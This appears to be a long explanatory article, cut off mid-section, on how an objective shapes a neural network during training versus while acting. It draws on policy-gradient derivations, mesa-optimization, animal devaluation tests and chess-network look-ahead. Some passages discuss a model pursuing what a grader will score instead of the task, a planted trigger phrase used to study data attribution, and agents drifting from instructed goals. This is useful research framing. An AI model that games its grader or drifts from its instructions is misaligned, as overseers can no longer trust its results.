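# Training-Time and Run-Time Roles of an Objective in a Neural Network

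## Training, acting and the two roles of an objective

In machine learning, an objective is a rule that scores outputs or outcomes as better or worse. Engineers use objectives to train neural networks, the programs behind current language models, image generators and many robots. An objective can affect a network's behavior in two ways. During training, it determines how the network's internal numbers change, and those numbers later produce the behavior. The finished network may also represent an objective and use it to choose what to do. These two effects can occur together or separately.

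### Training a network and running it

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a code for each word in a prompt, and passes them through the units layer by layer. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds the products, transforms the sum and passes on the result. The last layer's output is the network's answer, such as a label for the picture, the next word or a command to a motor. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

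Training sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random and produce useless outputs. The objective is usually a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from a known right answer, so lower is better. When nobody can supply the right answer for each case, engineers can use a reward, a number that a program or a human judge assigns to what the network did, so higher is better. Learning from rewards is called reinforcement learning, and the learner has to try actions to find out which ones lead to high rewards.

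With either kind of score, the training software estimates a gradient, which describes, for each weight, how much and in which direction the score would change if that weight changed slightly. A gradient update then moves all the weights a small step toward better scores, using a short formula to set the amount. Training repeats this step many times.

A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. In a trained network the weights fix the policy, so the same observation always yields the same output or the same probabilities over several outputs. Acting means running this mapping while the weights stay fixed. This computation need not use the loss or the reward, so an engineer could delete the code that computed the reward without changing the network's behavior. For this reason *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, an essay on reinforcement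 learning, strictly distinguishes training a policy from executing one. The essay argues that executing a policy produced by reward training need not give a system that acts to maximize the reward.

Training and acting overlap in time, because a network also acts during training. It makes an attempt with its current weights, the training algorithm updates them, and the network tries again. The difference between training and acting is whether the weights change, not whether the product has launched.

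### A network in a maze

In a hypothetical experiment, a small network steers a simulated mouse up the stem of a T-shaped maze to the junction, where it must turn left or right. The network's input is an image of what lies ahead. The training program returns a reward of 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, and in every trial a piece of cheese lies at the end of the left arm. At first the network turns left about half the time. After each rewarded left turn, an update makes a left turn at that junction slightly more likely. After several thousand trials, the network almost always turns left. The engineers then freeze the weights and run the network once more, and it turns left.

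The reward is part of the reason the network behaves this way. If the program had rewarded right turns, the weights would have come out differently and the network would now turn right. The objective's training-time role is its influence on behavior through the weight updates it caused.

Whether the reward also matters when the network turns depends on what training built. It may have built a stored habit, which only links the sight of the junction to the output "left". (Researchers call a policy amortized if it gives good answers directly, without working them out afresh.) Or it may have built a small planner, which predicts the reward for each arm and takes the arm with the higher prediction. In the planner, the objective also has a run-time role, which means it influences behavior through a representation of the objective that the network uses when acting.

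Nobody could tell the two networks apart by watching them in this maze, but changing their internals would reveal the difference. If an engineer swaps the planner's two predicted rewards, it turns right on the next trial without new training, because its response follows from those predictions. The habit has no predictions to swap, so making it turn right would mean rewiring the response itself.

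Psychologists have long used mazes of this kind. In the 1940s, Edward Tolman's laboratory ran rats in a plus-shaped maze on two tasks, which the review *Place vs. Response Learning* describes. The rats started from the north or south arm, and the food was in the east or west arm. In one task, the food stayed in the same arm wherever the rat started, so the rat had to learn a place. In the other, the food changed arms with the starting point so that the rat could always reach it by turning right. A rat from the north found food in the west arm, and a rat from the south found it in the east arm.

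A later guide to T-maze work with mice, *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol*, describes a test that distinguishes the two kinds of learning. The experimenter trains an animal to find food in one arm, such as the right, then rotates the maze by 180 degrees, leaving the landmarks in the room where they are. An animal that learned the place now turns left, while one that learned the turn still goes right. The test shows which cues the animal's choice depends on, but not whether it also depends on the food's value, since an animal could store "head for the window" as mechanically as "turn right".

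### Four cases

An objective may have both roles, one of them, or neither. The maze supplies an example of each.

| Roles | Objective | What happens in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Turn left | A planner predicts the reward for each arm and takes the better one. The same reward produced its weight updates. |
| Training-time only | Turn left | Past rewards tied the sight of the junction to a left turn. Nothing in the network scores the arms. |
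| Run-time only | Take the right arm, as a new instruction asks | The network takes in the instruction and uses it to pick an arm. This objective never produced an update. |
| Neither | End up near the west wall of the building | An observer fits this description to the left turns. Neither the training program nor the network contains it. |

When a language model first encounters a request in a prompt, the objective normally has only a run-time role. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) gives a simple example from robotics. Its trained policy receives the current state, a desired reference state, and a query that marks which features of the reference state count. One query may require only that a cube be in the right position, another that it have the right position and orientation, and a third that every feature match. Changing the query changes what counts as success without changing the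 weights.

Training still matters in such a case, because the network learned to use queries or follow instructions by training on other objectives. The new instruction itself has no training-time role. A role therefore belongs to a particular objective in a particular network, and one network can have several objectives in different roles.

Researchers disagree about how often a training reward also takes on the run-time role. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that this should not be expected by default. On this view, reward "chisels" computations into a network. If an agent earns reward for putting trash in a can, its computations at the time mostly concern trash, so the updates strengthen its recognizing and grabbing of trash, and a concern with reward need never arise. Turner adds that selection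 for high reward during training does not show that the agent will pursue reward, because evolution selected for reproductive success and did not produce creatures that pursue reproductive success above all.

The essay deals mainly with methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of the environment. In 2025 Turner conceded a gap in it. A language model learns from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may be present early, and training may well reinforce them. Whether this happens has to be checked empirically in each network.

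### Base, mesa- and behavioral objectives

AI safety researchers have their own terms for these ideas. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. Sometimes the trained network is also an optimizer. They then call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion by which it selects its outputs is its mesa-objective. The behavioral objective is what the system appears from outside to be optimizing or, more precisely, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement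 learning, a method for inferring a reward function from behavior, would recover.

The base objective corresponds closely to the training-time role, but a base objective does not always influence the network. If the maze network had happened never to turn left during training, every reward would have been zero, and in the simplest training methods a zero reward changes no weights.

The mesa-objective corresponds less closely to the run-time role. A mesa-objective always has that role, because an optimizer represents it and uses it to select outputs. But an objective can have the run-time role without being a mesa-objective. A policy like the one in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* can map a state and query directly to an action without comparing alternatives. The query guides the action, but the policy performs no search, so it is not an optimizer in the required sense. Objectives given in a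 prompt also fit awkwardly, because Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as one that the base optimizer found, whereas a user supplies the instruction in a prompt after training.

The base objective and mesa-objective can also differ in content. A planner trained to locate cheese and steer toward it would collect full reward on every training trial. If the cheese were in the right arm instead, the planner would turn right and earn nothing. The 2019 paper has a similar example, in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. If the agent were then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors or to the red objects.

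Arguably even bricks and bottle caps have behavioral objectives, though a bottle cap's may be only to behave like a bottle cap. Having a behavioral objective therefore implies neither role. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle because a designer looked for an object that would, but the cap runs no search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to separate what a system is optimized to do, which they call its purpose, from what it optimizes for, which they call its goal.

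By those definitions, the habit-only network has a purpose but no goal. This conclusion depends on the choice of definitions, and the same paper gives a reason to be cautious about them. It assumes that a coherent objective comes from internal search, but says in a footnote that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Precedents in biology

Biologists faced a similar problem much earlier. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its journey south on the night of August 25, and listed four causes. Two are ultimate causes, which account for the bird's genetic program. The bird would starve if it stayed, and its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The other two are proximate causes, which govern an individual's responses to its immediate surroundings.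 The days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass came through that day. Mayr held that a full understanding needs both kinds, and that biologists had often quarreled because each side had a different kind in mind. For instance, earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, and an experimenter then made very young tadpoles grow legs by feeding them thyroid gland. Both explanations can be right, because the first gives an ultimate cause and the second a proximate one.

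The training-time role of an objective resembles an ultimate cause, and the run-time role is one kind of proximate cause. The maze habit also has proximate causes, its weights and the sight of the junction, but neither is an objective.

In 1963, Niko Tinbergen drew a related distinction between four questions about any piece of animal behavior. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts three of them to machines: which engineering methods gave the machine a behavior, what internal mechanism produces it, and what purpose it serves. The training-time role belongs to the first question and the run-time role to the second. It is much less clear which role, if either, should answer the third.

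In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990) argue that people mistake the "goal" of evolution for the organism's own goal because feedback in evolution resembles goal-seeking in organisms. In a later chapter, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) call organisms "adaptation-executers" because selection built the mechanisms that regulate their behavior. When Susan salts her eggs, it is useful to ask what salt-preference mechanism humans have and how it served their ancestors, but a mistake to ask how Susan is increasing her fitness. Some of these mechanisms do seek goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but Tooby and Cosmides think that none of them represents maximal fitness as its goal, and they doubt that any computational system could.

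That last doubt does not apply to networks. The reward rule in the maze is a line of code that a network could easily compute, and a language model can read a description of the rule its trainers use to grade it. So a training objective can take on the run-time role, which fitness cannot do if Tooby and Cosmides are right.

The habit-only network does not represent the objective it was trained on, and authorities disagree about whether it has a goal that explains its behavior. Mayr said that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it has a program for doing so, and he counted a programmed computer as purposive in the same mechanical sense. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "goal" for systems that search by an objective they represent. Some philosophers hold that the history behind a trait can by itself settle what the trait is for, which would give the habit an aim even though nothing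 inside the network represents it. But once the weights are fixed, that history makes no further difference to which way the network turns.

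## How a training objective shapes the weights

The habit-only network in the maze learned to turn left from rewards that it does not represent. A single update shows how this can happen. The update rule below comes from policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that engineers use on both robots and language models.

### Deriving the update

Let w stand for all the network's weights together, and call one complete run an episode, whether it is a trip through the maze or an answer to a prompt. The weights make some episodes more probable than others. If p(e) is the probability of episode e under the current weights and R(e) is its total reward, the expected reward is

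J(w) = Σ p(e) R(e)

where the sum runs over every possible episode. To raise J, the training software needs its gradient, written ∇J. Changing the weights changes how probable an episode is, but not what the grader pays for it, so the gradient applies only to p:

∇J = Σ R(e) ∇p(e)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, which could write an astronomical number of different answers. Nor is it yet an average that one could estimate by running the network. But the gradient of log p(e) equals ∇p(e) divided by p(e), so p(e) ∇log p(e) can replace ∇p(e):

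∇J = Σ p(e) R(e) ∇log p(e)

The gradient of the expected value of R(e) is the average of R(e) ∇log p(e) over the episodes the current network produces, and the software can estimate it from a sample of episodes.

The probability of an episode is itself a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state, the probability π(a|s) that the policy gives to each action a in the state s where it occurred, and the probability of each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the workings of the maze do not depend on the weights, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain. After one episode, the software therefore changes the weights by

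α × R(e) × Σ ∇log π(a|s)

where the sum now runs over the steps of the episode and α is a small positive number, the step size. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, both reach this rule, which goes by the name REINFORCE.

The term ∇log π(a|s) gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action just taken more likely. It depends on the network and the action, not on the grader. The reward only scales the change. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction. In Lambert's sample training code, a score derived from the reward appears once, as a number that multiplies the log-probabilities of the words the model wrote.

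Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, such as the average reward of other attempts at the same prompt. An answer that earns less than the baseline then becomes less likely, even if its reward was positive. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing the expected gradient, as Shen and colleagues prove. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the average of ∇log π over those actions is zero. Multiplying that average by a constant baseline still gives zero.

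Some methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and supply the baseline. The critic learns about reward directly, but it takes no actions, and engineers can discard it after training.

### One weight in the maze

The maze network shrinks to a single weight t if its only decision is which way to turn. Let the probability of a left turn be p = sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is one half when t is 0 and approaches 1 as t grows. The expected reward is then p R(left) + (1 − p) R(right). Since the derivative of p with respect to t is p(1 − p), the exact gradient is

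p(1 − p) (R(left) − R(right))

The sampled rule gives the same result on average. A left turn changes t by (1 − p) R(left), and a right turn changes it by −p R(right). Weighting these changes by how often each turn occurs gives the formula above. Only the difference between the rewards affects the average update, so rewards of 11 and 10 would produce the same average update as rewards of 1 and 0.

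With rewards of 1 for left and 0 for right, a step size of 1 and a start at t = 0, the first gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The weight becomes 0.25 and the probability of a left turn rises to about 0.56. Repeating the step gives these values:

| Updates | t | P(left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4.53 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 |

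The steps shrink because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the habit becomes fixed.

Suppose that after 100 updates the engineers freeze the weight and swap the rewards, so that right turns now receive a reward of 1 and left turns receive 0. The network still turns left 98.9% of the time, however many trials they run. If they switch the updates back on, the first one lowers t by only about 0.01 and the probability of a left turn from 0.9893 to 0.9892. The network needs a little over 100 updates under the new rewards to return to even odds.

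### What the update leaves out

Because the reward multiplies the update for an action the network took, a reward for an action it never takes has no effect. An engineer could set a reward of a million points for entering the third arm of the maze, and the weights would be the same if the network never entered it. A reward for a rare action has only a small effect. If the network turns left once in a hundred trials, the average policy-gradient step is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Supervised training, with "left" given as the right answer every time, would raise log p directly, and its step would be 0.99. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) makes the same comparison for networks with more than two actions and finds that under REINFORCE the probability of the sampled action scales the step.

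The weight update does not use the reason for a reward either. The engineer may have rewarded the left turn because the cheese was there, because left was west, or for some unrelated reason, but the reward is 1 in each case. If two reward rules agree on every episode that occurs in training, the same starting weights and random choices lead to exactly the same final weights under both rules. Later sections discuss what this implies about which objective a network learned.

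A single score also gives little information about which part of a long episode earned it. The basic rule weights every action by the total reward, including rewards that came before the action, which it could not have affected. Engineers can remove those earlier rewards from the sum without changing the average gradient. But several common methods for language models still give every word of an answer the same score, so rewarding an answer makes its filler more likely as well as its decisive step.

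### The causal graph

The influence of the reward on the finished network runs along one path:

reward rule → rewards received → updates → weights → action ← current input

During training there is also a loop, since actions affect which rewards arrive. Once the weights stop changing, the loop is cut, and every route from a past reward to a present action passes through the weights or the current input. Statisticians say that a later cause screens off an earlier one when, with the later cause held fixed, the earlier one makes no further difference to the probability of the effect. Here,

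P(action | weights, input, past rewards) = P(action | weights, input)

An engineer could set the weight to 4.53 by hand in a fresh copy of the maze network, and the copy would turn left exactly as often as the trained one. For someone who already knows the weight and the input, learning that left turns earned a point during training doesn't help predict the next turn. Philosophers disagree about whether a cause screened off in this way can still help explain the turn.

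The result depends on all the weights staying fixed. If learning continues, the current weights alone don't determine later behavior, because new rewards can change them. Earlier rewards can also affect later updates, because many training programs add a running average of recent gradients to each new step. Two networks with identical weights but different training histories can therefore diverge at the next update.

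A network may also receive a reward as part of its input. A decision transformer, for example, takes in the total reward its user wants and outputs actions to match, and a language model's prompt may include earlier scores. Information about reward can then affect the network's actions even when its weights are frozen.

The weights screen off the training history from a model's behavior only for someone who knows the weights and can run the calculation. Nobody can tell what a large model will do by inspecting its billions of weights, so the training history remains useful evidence for people trying to predict it.

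### Reward as an updater

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner bases a general argument on this arithmetic and suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Suppose that in the trash-can example an engineer delivers the reward by pressing a button, and the robot becomes capable enough to represent the fact that the button triggers updates. On Turner's account, this alone gives the robot no motive to press the button, because pressing it doesn't put away any trash.

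Turner's essay makes a conceptual claim and a prediction. The conceptual claim is that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues. The derivation supports this, because the update rule does not require the network to represent the reward. The prediction is that agents trained this way will not come to value reward above all else. The derivation does not settle this, because an update strengthens whatever in the network made the rewarded action more likely. If a forecast of the reward contributed, the update strengthens the use of that forecast too. Turner accepts this and describes it as the most direct way for an agent to become a "reward optimizer", which would reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward.

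Turner bases the prediction partly on the fact that reward coincides with other things in training. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward favors pursuing reward, reaching goals, and reaching red things equally. Turner adds that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy typically assume far more exploration than a real agent will do, so a huge reward for taking a drug on the other side of the world may never shape the agent's behavior.

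In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that pursuing reward does have an advantage. Grading is never perfect, so a system that understands its situation well can usually earn slightly more reward by choosing whatever it expects the grader to score highly than by completing the task. Over time, gradient descent should favor the policy that earns more. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes, who studies learning in brains and machines, replied that an agent might come to value the task early, while reward and task completion still matched, and then deliberately avoid situations where they differ.

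Christiano's point gives a real reason to expect some pursuit of reward, but it compares finished policies. Gradient descent changes the current weights in small steps, so it may never reach a policy that would earn more reward. Other commenters on the essay questioned its novelty. Richard Ngo thought it overstated how many researchers had made the mistake, and Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, said that paper's argument about deception already assumed the essay's point.

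Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates the argument in terms of selection. The training software uses the reward to choose weights and never gives it to the network. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, until eventually there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. People often picture reinforcement learning instead as giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. Ringer applies the selection view to an agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level and kept running right when researchers moved the coin. This result is unsurprising under selection, because the training favored "go to the coin" and "go right" equally. If reward were an incentive, the agent would seem to have changed what it wanted.

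A network can compute a quantity that it is never given, so the fact that a model never receives the reward does not establish Ringer's claim that its learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward. For example, if the reward is the number of times the letter "e" appears in an answer, a network that counts its own e's and tries to produce more of them is pursuing exactly the quantity being rewarded. The breeding analogy is also flawed, because a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's genes affect its sitting, whereas a gradient measures how each weight affects the score.

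### Testing by retraining

The direct test of an objective's training-time role is to change the objective, retrain from the same starting point, and compare the results. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this with a simulated car controlled by a table rather than a neural network. For each situation and action, the table stores an estimate of future reward, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. Using a table allows an exact replay, in which the software runs through the recorded training experiences in their original order with chosen details altered.

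The full task was a 232-meter loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The original driver reached the goal from 33 of 40 new starting positions. The researchers then replayed the final 1,200 training episodes, keeping every experience and removing only the penalties for events such as collisions and leaving the road. The driver trained on this replay failed from all 40 positions, leaving the road each time. Since the experiences were the same, the difference came from the penalties.

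One recorded mistake shows how training affected a single choice. In episode 435, the car drove straight with the throttle open and left the road. The trained driver later preferred braking and steering left in that situation, by a margin of 6.14. Removing only the penalty for the mistake reduced the margin to 0.48, and removing the whole experience made the driver prefer to go straight.

The penalties mattered more at some stages of the training than at others. Removing them cut the successes from 40 to 9 on the loop without obstacles and from 34 to 10 on a stage with a pedestrian, but on a straight road all 40 runs succeeded with or without them. The replay also holds the recorded experiences fixed, whereas a driver that trained without penalties from the start would have tried different actions. The experiment shows that the objective has a role at training time, but it does not rule out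 a role at run time, because this driver compares stored estimates of reward when it acts.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large network for every example of interest costs too much, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Influence functions instead estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing demonstrations for robots, gives the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on some measure f of the network's behavior:

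influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the best weights would shift, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in behavior. The formula assumes that the losses are smooth, the weights minimize the training loss, and H is invertible.

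Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because each update changes the network's behavior and therefore the experiences it later learns from. *RL-IF* (2026) calls this non-local influence. *BXRL* (2026) notes that an earlier method by Hu and colleagues, which scores the experiences within one round of training, cannot measure these later effects.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, compared estimates with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. A short round of supervised training first linked the nonsense prompt "frobnitz" to the nonsense reply "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then added a bonus of 8 to the reward of some answers containing that reply. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted answers reduced the share of test prompts that drew the reply by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of other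 answers made no difference. In the first run, the reply still appeared about 65% of the time after retraining without the boosted answers, because the supervised training had already taught much of the habit.

The estimates did far worse. Methods that compared the gradients of training steps with the gradient for the planted reply picked out boosted answers with a precision of about 0.4, against about 0.09 by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone did about as well, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything. When Nautiyal looked at individual answers and corrected for their fluency, the results changed from run to run, and even between two batches of answers from the same trained model. Single words gave a more consistent signal. The gradient for "QZXBT" pointed in a similar direction to the target in all three runs, provided the target came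 from replies that contained the word.

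## How a network can consult an objective while acting

An objective has a run-time role if some state, in the network or its input, represents an outcome to bring about, and an experimenter can redirect the network's actions to suit a new outcome by changing only that state, with the weights fixed. The one-weight maze network has no such state, because nothing it computes depends on the reward rule.

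Cruder edits don't meet the requirement that the actions suit the outcome. An engineer can make any maze network turn right by adding a large number to its output for "right". In Tolman's plus-shaped maze, the network would then turn right from every starting point, whichever arm that led to. If the engineer instead changes the network's representation of its destination to the east arm, the network should turn right from the south and left from the north.

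In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made edits like this to a network that looks for cheese in mazes. The network's internal numbers, or activations, are arranged in map-like grids called channels, and they found 11 channels that track the location of the cheese. Changing a single activation could steer the network toward a different place. A failed edit is hard to interpret, though, because the information about the cheese was redundant, and a copy that the experimenter missed may still be guiding the network.

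### Search with a value estimate

The run-time role is easiest to see in a program that searches. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a prior probability, and the value head predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

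Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average predicted result of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the prior, N(s) and N(s,a) count visits to the position and to the move, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a quiet move has a prior of 0.7 and a sacrifice has a prior of 0.1, with c equal to 1. At first the search favors the quiet move. After 100 visits to the position, the quiet move has 90 visits and an average result of 0.10, and the sacrifice has 9 visits and an average of 0.60. The quiet move now scores about 0.18 and the sacrifice 0.70, so the search turns to the sacrifice. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

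The value estimate therefore has a run-time role. If an engineer reversed its sign without changing the weights, the same search would favor moves toward a loss, while modeling the opponent as trying to lose too. The priors would still favor good moves at first, but their influence fades as visits accumulate.

Training also stores the results of the search in the network. It moves the policy head's output toward the share of visits each move received, and the value head's output toward the final result (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). An engineer can then limit the search to a single position, so that the program plays the move the policy head rates highest. Leela Chess Zero, an engine in the AlphaZero tradition, remains strong under this limit. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024)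 reports a rating above 2600 for Leela's policy network on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues added randomness to its first five moves and measured ratings of about 2100 to 2300. Strong play alone therefore can't show that a program is consulting an estimate of who will win.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes iterative methods, which run an optimization for each new state, from amortized methods, which rely on weights already optimized over many states. AlphaZero combines the two, since its search starts from the stored policy and improves on it. A network can also fall between them by storing an estimate of future reward for each action and comparing the estimates when it acts, as the simulated car in *D'BEAST* did with a table. Such a network has amortized the evaluation but still chooses by predicted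 reward.

### Objectives in the input

Some policies receive an objective as input. The robot policy in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* did, and *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (2021) gives an example closer to the maze. Its agent learned to move around a simulated maze with two possible reward areas. Without information about the goal, it visited one area, then went to the other if the task was not complete. When the researchers gave it the observation it should expect at the goal, it planned a direct route there. It avoided collisions equally well in both conditions, so it could use the same motor skills with or without a specified goal.

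The input can also be an amount of reward. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) ran one trained model in a maze with three different target reward totals. The model earned more reward per step the closer it was to the goal, and larger targets led to more direct routes. The maze runs are only an illustration, but they show that consulting a reward differs from maximizing it, because a model that matches a modest target will take a less direct route than it could.

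Other networks receive rewards as observations. Suppose engineers train a network with a memory on thousands of T-mazes. The reward is in the left arm in half of the mazes and in the right arm in the rest, and the two kinds look identical. After each turn, the network receives the reward as an extra input. Training can teach it to try one arm and then keep choosing whichever arm holds the reward. After the engineers freeze the weights, the network still adapts to each new maze within a few trials, because its activations record where the reward was. Groups led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang trained networks on this principle in 2016.

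If an engineer falsely reports a reward of 1 after a right turn, this network will turn right again. A simple rule, "repeat the last turn if the number was 1", would produce the same result. Under that rule, the number is a cue to which arm is rewarded, and the network need not represent getting the reward as an outcome to bring about. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) draws a similar distinction for natural minds. On this view, a reward signal is evidence about a quantity of basic value that the mind represents and tries to increase, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about distance. The mind uses the signal to update its estimate of that value, which is distinct from the signal itself.

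A language model can consult an objective written in words. The objective may be in the prompt, or, before answering, the model may write out a rule it learned in training. An experimenter can edit this text and run the model again. If the answer changes to fit the edited rule, the rule has a run-time role. If the answer stays the same, the model was not using the written rule.

A model may stop following an instruction even when the instruction is still present. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, compared the goals that agents stated at the end of a simulation with their actions during it. The two generally matched, but the longer the agents had first spent on an instrumental task, the further both moved from the goal in their original instructions.

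### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. The rat presses during training in either case, so experimenters make the food worthless afterward, for example by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with a toxin, and then give it the lever again. They withhold the food during this test because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, the animal could otherwise learn afresh from the consequences of pressing.

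In a 1981 experiment of this kind, described in *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019), Adams and Dickinson gave rats one type of pellet for pressing a lever and another type regardless of what they did. Devaluing the earned pellet reduced pressing more than devaluing the free one, a difference that a general loss of appetite would not explain. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used two flavors of a liquid food and tested each mouse after 45 minutes of access to one or the other. After limited training, the mice pressed less if they had just consumed the flavor that pressing had earned.

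Suppose the planner in the maze stores separately that the left arm leads to cheese and that cheese is worth 1. Engineers then lower the cheese's value to −1, either by giving the planner a reward of −1 for eating cheese in a separate box or by editing the stored number. The planner now predicts −1 for the left arm and 0 for the right, so it turns right on its first new trial. The habit network has no estimate of what cheese is worth, so it keeps turning left.

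In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described the difference in computational terms. One system works out the consequences of actions from a model of the world, and another stores an overall value for each action without a record of which outcome produced it. They proposed that the brain has both and relies on whichever is less uncertain. A third maze network fits the description of the second system:

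| Network | What it stores | First trial after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A link from the junction to "left" | Turns left |
| Stored values | Left is worth 1, right is worth 0 | Turns left |
| Planner | Left leads to cheese, and what cheese is worth | Turns right |

A network with stored values uses predicted reward to choose its actions, but it fails the devaluation test because its number for "left" is no longer linked to cheese. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a network acts on the current value of the outcome, but a network that fails may still consult an objective.

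Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, also warn that if a weak manipulation leaves an outcome with some of its value, researchers can mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. Long training does not reliably produce habits either. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that actions in many studies stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Anthony Dickinson argued that the amount of training matters less than whether the animal still experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much it gets. On this account, the same activity can be a goal-directed action or a habit, depending on that experience.

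Changing the value of the outcome tests only one of the two conditions psychologists usually set for goal-directed action. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines a goal-directed action as one that is also sensitive to changes in the causal link between the action and its consequences. In the maze, engineers could test this by letting the network see that the cheese has moved to the right arm. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed criteria for attributing intentions to animals. In a later reply to critics, they stressed the criteria's practical value over their logical force, because no single claim about a belief can be tested on its own.

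*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two versions of the test for machines. In the first, researchers set the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it. This works only if the agent can learn from that phase, so it has no effect on an agent whose weights are frozen and that receives no reward as input. In the second, researchers tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. This version is easy to run on a language model but harder to interpret, since the model may treat the statement as an instruction to stop.

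### Look-ahead in a chess network

Engineers wrote AlphaZero's search, but researchers have also looked for planning that a network learned during training. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes weaker from stronger evidence of such planning. A probe, a simple model that tries to read a plan from the network's activations, can show that information about the plan is present. To show that the network uses this information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. In the language models the paper examined, strong probe results did not guarantee that changing the information would change the output.

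Jenner and colleagues looked for both kinds in Leela's policy network, with the external search switched off. To find positions where simple rules of thumb fail, they started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one winning line, which consists of the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move, counted in the paper as the third move.

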